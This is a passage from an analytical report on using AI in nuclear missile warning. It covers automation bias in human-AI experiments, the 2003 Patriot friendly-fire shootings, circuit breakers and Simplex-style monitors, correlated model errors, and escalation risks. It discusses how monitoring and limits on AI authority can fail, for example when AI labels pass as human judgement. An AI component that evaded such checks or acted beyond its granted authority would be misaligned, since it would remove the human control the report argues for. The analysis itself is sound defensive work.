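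Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust much more common than excessive trust. That figure looks too high. The cadets' 516 trials roughly match the number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice, and about half of that advice should have been correct. The 229 reported rejections would then mean that the cadets rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. Since they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, the count probably includes many trials in which they already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

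The cadets' training may explain why they followed bad advice less often than the civilians. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. However, the civilians took part three years earlier, before chatbots were common, and the cadets were volunteers from one institution.

In both experiments, the researchers prepared the advice that was labelled as coming from AI. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews medical trials closer to real use. In one, GPT-4 raised accuracy in assessing chest pain from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. In a larger trial across 13 US states, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points.

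Based on the larger trial, AI would improve average accuracy if it were biased in fewer than about 20 to 28 per cent of cases. But average accuracy is a poor guide for nuclear warning, because one accepted error could do more harm than thousands of correct answers could offset.

If the software produced one false attack report a year, the rest of the system could let through only one in 9,100 such reports under the illustrative target. Four reviewers in a row who each accepted 8.3 per cent of false reports, or about one in 12, could meet that target if their errors were independent, but three could not. Independence is doubtful, because in experiments that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag.

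The 8.3 per cent figure comes from students who had seconds to identify an aircraft, so it isn't an estimate of how a warning crew would perform. But a crew that was the only safeguard would have to do about 750 times better than the students.

### Ignoring the machine, and losing concentration

Operators may also learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about nine in ten people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms had proved true. An American warning crew that behaved this way would dismiss nearly every track, because there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one.

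Rare events are also easier to overlook. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Real events would still be rare if software removed 80 per cent of false tracks, because 240 false tracks would remain for every real event. Crews may do better than the participants did, since a large missile's plume is easier to see than a tool in a cluttered image.

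John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, considers constant vigilance an unrealistic demand. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls a general who asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His evidence is professional experience rather than an experiment, but he warned the Army about the problem in 1992, eleven years before Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

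Better software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If software produces ten false attack reports a year and crews catch 99 per cent of them, one gets through every ten years. If an upgrade cuts the number to one a year, but crews come to trust the software and catch only 90 per cent, the rate is the same. Testers therefore have to measure the software and the crew together.

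Operators can also cause deaths by distrusting a system that is right. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's inquiry made a narrower claim, that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. On either account, the crew would have done better to rely on the system.

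### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot uses a radar and computers to find aircraft and missiles, then fires interceptors at them. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The computer of a Patriot missile battery classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as a friend and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

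The crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. But they lacked most of what a person needs to correct a machine. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

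Faults elsewhere made the crew's task harder. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted identification system had failed without alerting the airmen, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted system, so two checks that looked separate were both unavailable.

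Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds an Army briefing's explanation that Patriot officers' skills in keeping track of everything in the air had "atrophied" after 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles.

After the Tornado shooting, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. As Hawley describes it, the officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that his order would allow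 the system to fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, put more of the blame on the system's design. The panel concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

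The F/A-18 case shows why giving operators a larger role isn't enough. Commanders had just done so, but the officer misunderstood what his order would do. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and this explains both shootings better than the number of people involved does.

Unlike Patriot crews, nuclear warning crews can't fire anything and don't usually have to defend themselves within a minute. Several more people would also have to accept their report before a launch, but those people help only if they have information that the crew lacked.

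### What helps, and by how much

In the best medical test, the trial across 13 states, explaining the AI's reasoning did little to protect clinicians from its errors. Biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, and Stein reports that the difference was not statistically significant. An explanation can make a wrong answer look well supported, so designers of warning systems should not count explanations as a safeguard.

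Telling trained people how well engineers have tested a system may be more useful. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they said it was still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. These figures combine right and wrong advice from both AI and people, so they show that the cadets paid attention to the label but not whether it made them more accurate.

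Better evidence supports having operators record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when the interface made them think first, for instance by answering before the AI did, than when it only added explanations. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered first, and some still switched to wrong answers, so answering first reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

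The workload looks manageable if software filters the events first. Crews see about nine potential missile events an hour, which would fall to about two if the software removed 80 per cent of the false ones. Crews could record a judgement on each remaining event before seeing the AI's label, and do the same for a random sample of rejected events to check the filter. Commanders would then have a record of how often crews changed their judgement after seeing the label, and whether the change was for the better.

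Showing crews the raw sensor data first would help them most when the software has misread good data. Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, and an icon can hide how poorly a track fits its label. The Royal Air Force inquiry judged that a fuller air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado, though it did not measure this effect. Reading raw data takes skill, which crews may lose if software normally does it for them, so they would need regular shifts without the AI.

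Responsibility also affects how carefully people check. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both commission and omission, while following a procedure did not give the same protection. Commanders could hold a named officer responsible for checking the evidence, but they should not punish an officer who checked carefully and reached the wrong answer, since that may teach crews that agreeing with the machine is safer for their careers.

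Drills with planted errors give people experience of a machine being wrong. According to Stein, aviation training works better when pilots face deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them about failures, although some bias remains. Patriot training now includes incidents like those of 2003, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Drills should therefore vary the errors. Like tests with simulated attacks, they should also stay off the live warning system.

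Trainers can also plant errors to measure how often a crew catches them. As with missed launches, demonstrating a 99 per cent success rate would take 299 catches in a row. At one planted error a week, that would take almost six years, so commanders would have to combine results from many crews. The result would still apply only to the kinds of error the trainers had thought to plant.

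## Fail-safe design and circuit breakers inside the warning system

A missile warning system, unlike a reactor, has no safe way to shut down. If crews switch it off, they can't see an attack, and leaders in a crisis may take the outage as a sign that one has begun. Blair wrote that NORAD was once prepared to draw that conclusion.

A fail-safe design must leave the system in the least dangerous state available after a failure. For AI in a warning system, this means that the software no longer influences the official assessment, the sensor data keep flowing, and everyone who uses the data knows what has happened.

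STRATCOM's 2011 instruction on missile warning contains a cruder safeguard. According to Hayes, it requires a theatre warning site that is sending false reports to stop them, if necessary by disabling its dissemination systems until the problem is corrected. This also stops true reports, but theatre commanders can accept the risk because other sites, including ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan, receive data from some of the same satellites. A national system that sent everything through one AI program would have no other site to fall back on, so its breakers should cut off the software's authority without interrupting the flow of information.

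### The anatomy of a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker has four parts: what it monitors, when it trips, what it cuts off, and who or what resets it. American stock markets have one that halts trading. According to the legal news site JD Supra, it monitors the S&P 500 share index and trips when the index falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day. It cuts off trading in shares, options and futures. After a 7 per cent fall, a timer resets it in 15 minutes.

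Regulators needed several attempts to set those levels. In 1998, they raised them to 10, 20 and 30 per cent so that prices could fall further before a halt (Los Angeles Times, *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*). In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 9 per cent without tripping the breaker. The stock exchange IEX (2020) describes a consensus that a halt would have been better, and regulators then lowered the levels. The 7 per cent breaker tripped four times in March 2020. Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022) reports that the exchanges' own trade association found that share returns stabilised on average.

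The analogy with stock market circuit breakers has limits. Pausing a warning system for 15 minutes isn't safe in the way that closing a market is, because a missile would keep flying. Market breakers are triggered by the S&P 500, which anyone can look up, but nobody can directly observe how wrong a classifier is at a given moment. Regulators also had real crashes to learn from, while a warning system may never experience the attack it was built for.

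Two stock-market practices would still be useful in warning systems. First, in a filing published by the SEC, the US markets regulator, the New York Stock Exchange proposed to join every industry-wide test of the breakers and to help write a report after every halt. Second, markets write down exceptions in advance. For example, a 7 per cent fall does not stop trading if it happens after 3:25 p.m. By contrast, the theatre warning rule lets the site commander decide whether operators can release a report with one action instead of two in a crisis.

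The table applies the four parts to seven possible breakers in a warning system, most of them proposals rather than documented American practice.

| Breaker | Monitors | Trips when | Cuts off | Who resets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health check | Clocks, detectors, links, test labels | A reading is outside its limits | The AI's use of that sensor | Sensor crew, after a test signal |
| Abstention | How far an event differs from the training data | The difference passes a set limit | The AI's label for that event | Nobody; the crew classifies the event |
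| Verified fallback | The AI's outputs and delays | An output breaks a physical rule or arrives late | The AI's control of the display | Duty engineer |
| Agreement of channels | Infrared and radar reports | Only one reports a missile | "Confirmed" status | The second sensor, by detecting the missile |
| Limit on AI authority | The evidence for a higher confidence level | All of it came through AI | The rise in confidence | A named officer who has seen other evidence |
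| Human conference | Any request to go to the next level | Always | The move to that level | The senior officer on the call |
| Withdrawal | Errors over weeks and months | Errors pass a set number | All use of the model | An independent test body |

Some of these safeguards may have to be added to software already in use. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop broadly agreed that some nuclear command systems already use AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing.

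### Breakers at the sensors and in the software

STRATCOM's instruction already includes a form of sensor health check. Each theatre site rates itself by whichever is worst among its sensor, processor and communications. A satellite system gets the top rating in an area only if two satellites see the whole area from different angles. An automatic check could also look for a drifting clock or a test label, and stop the AI from using the affected data.

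The check can reduce coverage by rejecting healthy sensors. If it wrongly rejected each of two healthy sensors 1 per cent of the time, the country would be without two-sensor confirmation for about a week a year. The check can also miss a fault that engineers didn't anticipate or that occurs somewhere else, as in June 1980, when the sensors were healthy and the fault was in the equipment that relayed their reports. An adversary could also trip the check by jamming a sensor. Theatre sites must report the cause of an outage and when they expect to recover, and a national system should do the same, since an explained outage is less alarming than an unexplained one.

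With **abstention**, the software passes an unfamiliar event to the crew. The event should stay on the screen as "unresolved", because a default of "no threat" would turn every abstention into a possible missed attack. Abstention takes up the crew's time, and more of it in wartime. Hayes notes that in recent wars hundreds of missiles may be fired in a day. If 100 arrived in ten minutes and the software abstained on a fifth of them, the crew would have to judge an unresolved event every 30 seconds.

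Abstention fails when the software doesn't detect that an event is unfamiliar, as happened in the tests under severe simulated cloud. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors that detect unfamiliar data, because they depend on the same training data as the model they check.

The **verified fallback** comes from the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A simple safe controller can take over, and a monitor decides when it should. Engineers have applied the idea to aircraft and spacecraft. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller has to be simple enough to verify and able to keep or restore safety.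 It doesn't have to do everything the high-performance controller does.

In a warning centre, the fallback could be a conventional program that shows every track meeting fixed criteria for heat, speed and duration. Engineers could verify that it always displays such a track within a stated time and never hides it. The crew would again have to distinguish missiles from clouds, because engineers couldn't verify that the program does this. Adelard doubts that conventional software can usually replace an AI component and expects most handovers to go to a person. Missile warning is a partial exception, because crews did the job with conventional software before AI was an option.

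The monitor is harder to build. An aircraft's monitor can measure altitude and speed and calculate how close the aircraft is to danger. A warning monitor has no equivalent measurement. To judge whether "not a missile" is a dangerous answer, it would have to determine whether the object is a missile, and if a simple program could do that, the AI would be unnecessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture from control to perception, which is closer to the warning problem, but it covers autonomous machines that operate continuously, not the detection of very rare attacks.

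A warning monitor could still catch some errors by tripping if the AI dismissed an object that was accelerating like a rocket, gave two labels to one track, or exceeded its time limit. It shouldn't rely much on the AI's stated confidence, which Adelard calls at best an approximation.

When the fallback takes over, the stray tracks return, and the crew's load could rise from about two tracks an hour to nine. That is manageable on an average day but harder during a war, when unusual data are also more likely to trip the monitor. The handover could take much of the two minutes the crew has for a first judgement, so the fallback should run all the time on its own screen. The AI should not be able to restore its own control after the monitor trips.

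### Breakers between the crew and the president

**Agreement between separate channels** is the oldest of these safeguards. A warning counts as confirmed only when infrared and radar both detect a missile. In the illustrative timeline, this rule delays confirmation by about six minutes, and a launch that only one sensor detects is never confirmed. These drawbacks are smaller if the system can still pass on a warning labeled as unconfirmed. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that infrared indications alone might be enough to wake the president. (Peter L. Hays is a former Pentagon space adviser, not the Nautilus Institute's Peter Hayes.) Waking a president on one sensor's evidence is reasonable if everyone on the call knows that only one sensor has detected a launch.

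A **limit on AI authority** would prevent AI output alone from raising the official confidence level. The software could flag a track for the crew, but an officer would need evidence that had not passed through an AI model before raising the level. The software should not be able to close a case by itself either.

The limit has to cover missile-type labels as well as alert levels. STRATCOM's instruction warns that the type an operator assigns to a missile "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". A program that only labels the missile type could therefore trigger those actions.

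This rule has no drawback when another source agrees with the AI, but if the AI is the first to recognise a faint or unfamiliar missile, the official level would stay low until radar or a person confirmed it. Adelard describes the same trade-off in civil systems, where tighter limits make AI easier to monitor but remove some of the reason for using it.

The limit could fail in two ways. An officer might agree with the AI's label and enter it as a human judgement, much as the analyst in the Chinese ship case turned a chatbot's answer into a standard report. AI could also supply two apparently separate pieces of evidence. If it had labelled the infrared track and written the intelligence report, NORAD's old rule that any two indications justified high confidence would be met without evidence from outside the software. Each indication therefore needs a record of which models handled it.

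Official policy doesn't yet go this far. In the 2025 statement that Hays quotes, General Cotton promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning, but the statement includes no requirement for what that human must have seen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, warns that human control of the final launch decision may not be enough to stop an AI mistake.

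The **human conference** differs from the other breakers because it trips every time. Hays describes a series of scripted calls that begins with assessing the warning data and may end with transmitting an order. A conference works as a breaker only if someone on the call has separate information and can stop the process.

The script for theatre warning shows how much the default matters. The convener polls each participant and, if one doesn't answer, reports "Nothing Heard" and carries on. The missile warning centre gives a "worst case" and identifies any information it knows to be false. This procedure suits a warning that sends soldiers to shelters, but in a call that could lead to a nuclear launch, the convener should treat a silent radar site as missing evidence, not as agreement.

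A compulsory pause of three minutes would take nearly a third of the president's ten minutes in the illustrative timeline. By Barrett and colleagues' estimate, it would let officers resolve about 58 per cent of the false alarms still open. If a submarine attack allowed only 3.25 minutes, the same pause would use almost all of that time, so the length of the pause would have to depend on the missiles' flight time.

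Hays suggests that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, leaving time for longer conferences with more people. But if everyone in the conference reads the same AI summary, extra participants add little protection. At least one participant should have a display that doesn't depend on the AI.

### Withdrawing a model whose errors drift

Crews see thousands of stray tracks a month, so errors on those tracks would quickly show that a model was getting worse. Missed missiles are more important errors but much harder to count.

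Suppose a model is allowed to miss 1 per cent of real launches and is withdrawn after two misses in twelve months. With five or six real launches a month, a model that just met the limit would still be withdrawn in about one year in seven. If the miss rate rose to 10 per cent, the second miss would come after nearly four months on average, so the rule would do little in a crisis that began soon after the rise. The rule would fail altogether if reviewers used the model's own labels to decide which tracks had been missiles.

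An office outside the development team should control the model's return to service. STRATCOM's instruction gives its Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office strict control over the system's architecture and procedures, partly through boards that review changes. That office could require full retesting before accepting a retrained model.

Each breaker adds to the chance that a real warning will be delayed. If each of the seven delayed 1 per cent of real warnings, independently of the others, about 7 per cent would be delayed at least once. This is another reason why a tripped breaker should lower a warning's status but leave it visible.

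### Why redundancy disappoints

The usual way to make an unreliable component safe is to add another and require them to agree. Suppose two channels each wrongly report a missile on 1 harmless event in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 event in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's errors have a cause that affects both. The shared errors alone come to

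0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or 1 event in 20,000, about fifty times as many. The 5 per cent is an illustration, since no public figure exists for warning sensors. With 500 confusable events a year, the country would get a falsely confirmed attack every 40 years instead of every 2,000. Neither figure meets the illustrative target of one in 9,100 years.

The next table compares three voting rules, assuming that each channel misses 5 per cent of real launches and that all shared errors affect every channel.

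| Rule | False reports if errors are independent | False reports if 5% share a cause | Launches missed if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels | 1 in 500 | 1 in 510 | 0.25% |
| Both of two channels | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 9.75% |
| Any two of three channels | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 0.7% |

A third channel greatly reduces missed launches but does not reduce false reports with a shared cause. Requiring all three channels to agree would still give about 1 false report in 20,000 events, compared with 1 in a billion if their errors were independent.

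Copies of the same software provide the least protection. *GURU* cites a 2026 study by Liu and Ma of digital controls in nuclear plants, where faults shared by every copy are the dominant concern and using different designs is the established defence. The American infrared system described in the 2011 instruction could run two ground sites in parallel, with one in charge and the other as backup. The backup helps if one site burns down or loses power, but if both sites ran the same classifier, they would make the same mistake.

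Different models can also share errors. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five language models 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between the models' results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two models succeed and fail together. For two channels that each have an error rate p and whose errors have a correlation r:

P(both wrong) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

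If p is 1 in 1,000, both are wrong on 1 event in 2,600 at a correlation of 0.38, and on 1 in 1,500 at 0.65. The earlier 5 per cent example corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05. Results from chatbots doing arithmetic can't be used to estimate the correlation between missile classifiers, but they show that different products don't necessarily fail independently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that were individually accurate, and between models that shared a developer or an underlying design. An agency that bought the two best models from one company might therefore get less protection than it expected.

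Testers can measure the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. In the two-channel example, the result would be 0.05 per cent if errors were independent and 2.6 per cent if 5 per cent of each channel's errors had a shared cause. With that shared cause, testers would need about 60,000 harmless events to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one joint error. To show that the joint error rate was below one in a million, they would need three million events without a joint error.

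### How fusion creates a shared cause

*Synergistic Simplex* recommends using different algorithms or sensors rather than duplicates of the same one, and dual phenomenology does this with sensors. Combining the data from both types of sensor in a single model that outputs one score removes much of the benefit, because one fault in the model's code, clock or training can affect how it interprets both.

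The model may also learn to rely on one sensor. If a strong infrared signal preceded a radar track in nearly every training example, the model might treat a faint or doubtful radar echo as confirmation whenever the infrared signal was strong.

A single score can hide disagreement between sensors even when the software works as designed. Suppose a missile is 99.97 per cent likely based on the infrared data alone, but only 12 per cent likely based on the radar data alone. A simple way to combine these estimates is to add their log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds. These are about +8 and −2, which add up to +6, or 99.8 per cent. An officer who saw only that figure would think an attack was nearly certain, even though the radar data alone made it unlikely. If the system required both sensors to report a missile, the warning would remain unconfirmed.

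A fused model might still be more accurate than either sensor. If it were wrong on 1 harmless event in 10,000, its error rate would be a tenth of each channel's in the earlier example. But it would be twice as likely to give a false report as two separate channels with a 5 per cent shared cause, and a hundred times as likely as two independent ones. Crews could use fusion to track objects and decide where to look first, while the confirmation rule used each sensor's data separately, before fusion.

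Cold War analysts disagreed about how far to trust a warning because two sensors agreed. A study by the contractor McDonnell Douglas, which the National Security Archive has published, called the chance of matching false alarms from two different warning systems "infinitesimal". It assumed that only the sensors could cause false alarms, which was disproved in 1979 when test data on NORAD's screens caused one.

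### The option of not launching on warning

If a president plans to launch under attack, all these breakers have to operate before the warheads land. A policy of riding out the attack, which means retaliating only after warheads have landed, removes that deadline. It also stops a false alarm from leading directly to a retaliatory launch, because the president would wait for actual explosions, which are clearer evidence of an attack than any classifier, vote or conference can provide.

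According to Hays, the United States deliberately keeps unclear which policy it would follow, and its plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and riding out the whole attack. He calls launching after the first explosions "launch under attack", but here the term means launching before any warhead lands.

Military planners have defended the option to launch on warning mainly as a way to prevent war. The National Security Archive's documents show that planners at Strategic Air Command worried in 1968 that Soviet submarines could explode warheads above American missile fields and pin the missiles in their silos. They considered firing on warning the best military answer, though politically unacceptable. In 1970 Harold Brown, later defence secretary, argued that the ability to launch on warning would make a Soviet strike on the silos "a relatively risky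 and unattractive" proposition. According to a 1978 Pentagon study, a credible option might also strengthen deterrence by leaving Soviet leaders very uncertain about the result of a first strike.

The same study's analysts opposed relying on launch on warning, writing that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Paul Nitze, a veteran official with hawkish views on the Soviet Union, called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, although he thought vulnerable silos might force the United States into it. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, reportedly said the country would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 missiles to be sure enough survived.

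Other critics doubted that the option would achieve much. In 1979 Odom, who also distrusted the warning sensors, pointed out that the missiles would strike conventional targets and Soviet silos that were already empty. Their explosions could also destroy American warheads arriving in a later attack. A 1981 Pentagon report found that a Soviet submarine attack on command posts and communications would leave the United States 3.5 minutes to assess the warning, decide and send the order, and that no combination of systems and procedures was fast enough.

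That finding may no longer hold, because the Reagan administration spent heavily on better communications in the following years. Odom's points about targets may be outdated as well, since planners later expanded the option to include bombers and submarines.

Several planners thought the United States should have the ability to launch on warning but not depend on it. In a 1975 report, the research organisation RAND recommended developing the ability for its deterrent value, but advised against announcing the policy. RAND didn't think the silo missiles were important enough to justify relying on it. In a 1981 directive, President Reagan likewise said the United States would not rely on launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners uncertain. He also called for launching bombers on warning, because they can be recalled.

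The main dispute is whether a president who has the option to launch on warning can resist using it when an alarm comes. K. Wayne Smith, a White House analyst in the early 1970s, feared that the option could push one side to act hastily in a crisis. The deterrence argument doesn't fully address his concern, because it covers how the threat might prevent an attack but not what a president should do about a doubtful warning. A president could privately decide never to launch on warning and keep most of the deterrent effect, since an adversary couldn't be sure of that decision. For the same reason, the adversary wouldn't be reassured and would keep its own forces ready.

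De-alerting goes further by changing the weapons so that nobody can launch them quickly. Crews might open a safety switch in each silo or store warheads separately, which would delay a launch by hours or days. Supporters say that this would still work if a leader panicked, and that inspectors might be able to verify some versions. Opponents answer that both sides might race to restore their missiles in a crisis, and that whichever finished first might be tempted to strike. Keeping enough submarines at sea reduces that temptation, so de-alerting silo missiles is safer for a country with a secure submarine force than for one without.

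The physical safeguards would also need checking. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force secretary assured Kennedy that the first Minuteman missiles were under special safety conditions and would take hours to launch. According to the National Security Archive, they could have been launched immediately.

George W. Bush criticised high alert as a presidential candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither changed the posture in office. The Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon. Even if a later president changed it, false warnings would still be dangerous, because they could send bombers into the air and raise alert levels that a rival was watching.

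## How errors could escalate a crisis between states, and what could interrupt it

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict widens without any side intending it. An AI error in a warning or intelligence system could cause this in two main ways. A leader might launch missiles in response to an attack that isn't happening, or might put nuclear forces on alert because of a wrong assessment, which a rival could mistake for preparations to attack. A mistaken launch would unfold within an hour or so, while an exchange of alerts could take days, so a safeguard that suits one may be useless for the other.

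### A false warning answered by a launch

If software labels a harmless event as an attack on the United States and nobody catches the error, the president could order a launch. In the illustrative timeline for a thirty-minute flight, American missiles leave their silos 25 to 30 minutes after the supposed attack began, and the rival's satellites detect them about two minutes later. The rival's infrared and radar data agree because these missiles are real. Its checks for false alarms would therefore confirm the launch, and better AI would only make it more certain that it was under attack.

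When no warheads arrived at minute 30, American leaders would realise their mistake, but their own missiles would still have at least 25 minutes to fly. They couldn't destroy the missiles in flight, because deployed missiles, unlike test missiles, don't carry self-destruct devices. They could tell the rival how many missiles they had launched, where these were heading, and that no more would follow. The rival would have reason to doubt the message, since a deliberate attacker could send the same one to delay retaliation. A leader prepared to ride out an attack could wait to see whether the message was true, but one who planned to launch under attack would have to decide before the missiles landed.

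### An alert that looks like preparation

An exchange of alerts could begin when one country's software misreads a rival's military exercise as preparation for war. The country's leader responds by dispersing bombers and sending mobile missile launchers into the field. The rival's satellites photograph these movements, and the rival puts its own forces on alert. The first country now has real evidence that the rival is preparing for war, even though the software's original assessment was false.

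Suppose the rival puts the chance of an attack in any month at 0.1 per cent, and that an alert like this would precede 90 per cent of real attacks but also occur in 5 per cent of months without one. Seeing the alert should raise the rival's estimate to about 1.8 per cent. That is still low, but it would make a missile warning much more credible. If the rival's missile detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm in ten years, the alert raises the estimated chance that an alarm is real from 11 to 68 per cent. One country's intelligence error could therefore make a false alarm in the other country more believable.

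*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike without using machine learning. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise.

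Leonard Perroots, an American general in Europe, learned of the Soviet activity and chose not to raise his forces' alert level, so Soviet analysts had no American response to interpret. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the officers involved had acted correctly, but on instinct. Historians still disagree about how seriously Moscow feared an attack.

Even an accurate assessment can escalate a crisis if it arrives before the information that explains it. Suppose a state moves its launchers in the morning and announces that evening that the move was part of an exercise. Analysts in a rival state who need two days to notice the movement will read the announcement before they report. Software that detects the movement in ten minutes gives the rival's leader an accurate report with no explanation, and the leader may put forces on alert before the announcement.

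States could use the time they save with AI to ask a rival what it is doing, but some want to use it to act faster than their adversaries. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI this way.

### Satellites and networks with two jobs

Specialists call the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, or their support systems, entanglement. American infrared satellites watch for a nuclear attack, but they also detect the shorter-range missiles used in regional wars and help missile defences respond, so an adversary in a conventional war would have good reason to jam them. American commanders would see only that they were losing part of their nuclear warning, and that a nuclear strike might be about to follow. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the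 United States warned that it might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its warning systems.

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. American officials worried that Moscow might think Ukraine was weakening Russia's nuclear deterrent. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but a similar strike during a direct war between nuclear states might be harder to interpret.

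AI could increase entanglement if one program handled both conventional missile defence and nuclear warning. The data-fusion engine that the Defense Innovation Unit wants for space and missile threats might draw on the same satellites as nuclear warning. An adversary who broke into the engine to weaken conventional missile defence could also corrupt nuclear warning, perhaps unknowingly. Separate software for nuclear warning would reduce this risk, although the two programs might still share sensors.

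People may also exploit such weaknesses deliberately. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran wargames with military officers, officials and academics, some of whom could use a cyber weapon against the opponent's NC3. Schwartz and Horowitz report that many used it, and that in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with the weapon launched a nuclear attack.

### Machines reacting to machines

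Two automated systems can produce a result that neither owner wanted, even if both work as designed. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set the price of a book about flies based on the other seller's price. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of adjustments raised the price by about 27 per cent, and it passed $23 million before anyone intervened.

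Alert levels could behave in the same way. Suppose each state responds to a one-unit rise in the other's readiness by raising its own by k units. After both have responded, the first state's new rise is k² times its original one. If k is 0.8, the rise in each round is 64 per cent as large as in the round before, so the exchange dies out. If k is 1.1, the rise grows by 21 per cent each round and reaches about ten times its original size after 12 rounds.

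Faster software gives people less time to stop the exchange, though it doesn't change whether the exchange would die out on its own. Twelve rounds take twelve days at one round a day, but only twelve hours at one an hour. Neither state can test in advance whether the exchange would die out, because neither has the other's software. No public evidence shows any state letting software change its nuclear alert level on its own, so the more immediate danger is that officers will approve each recommended step too quickly. Limiting how many steps a state may take in a day without contacting its rival would slow the exchange even if both states' software were wrong.

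### Finding hidden missiles

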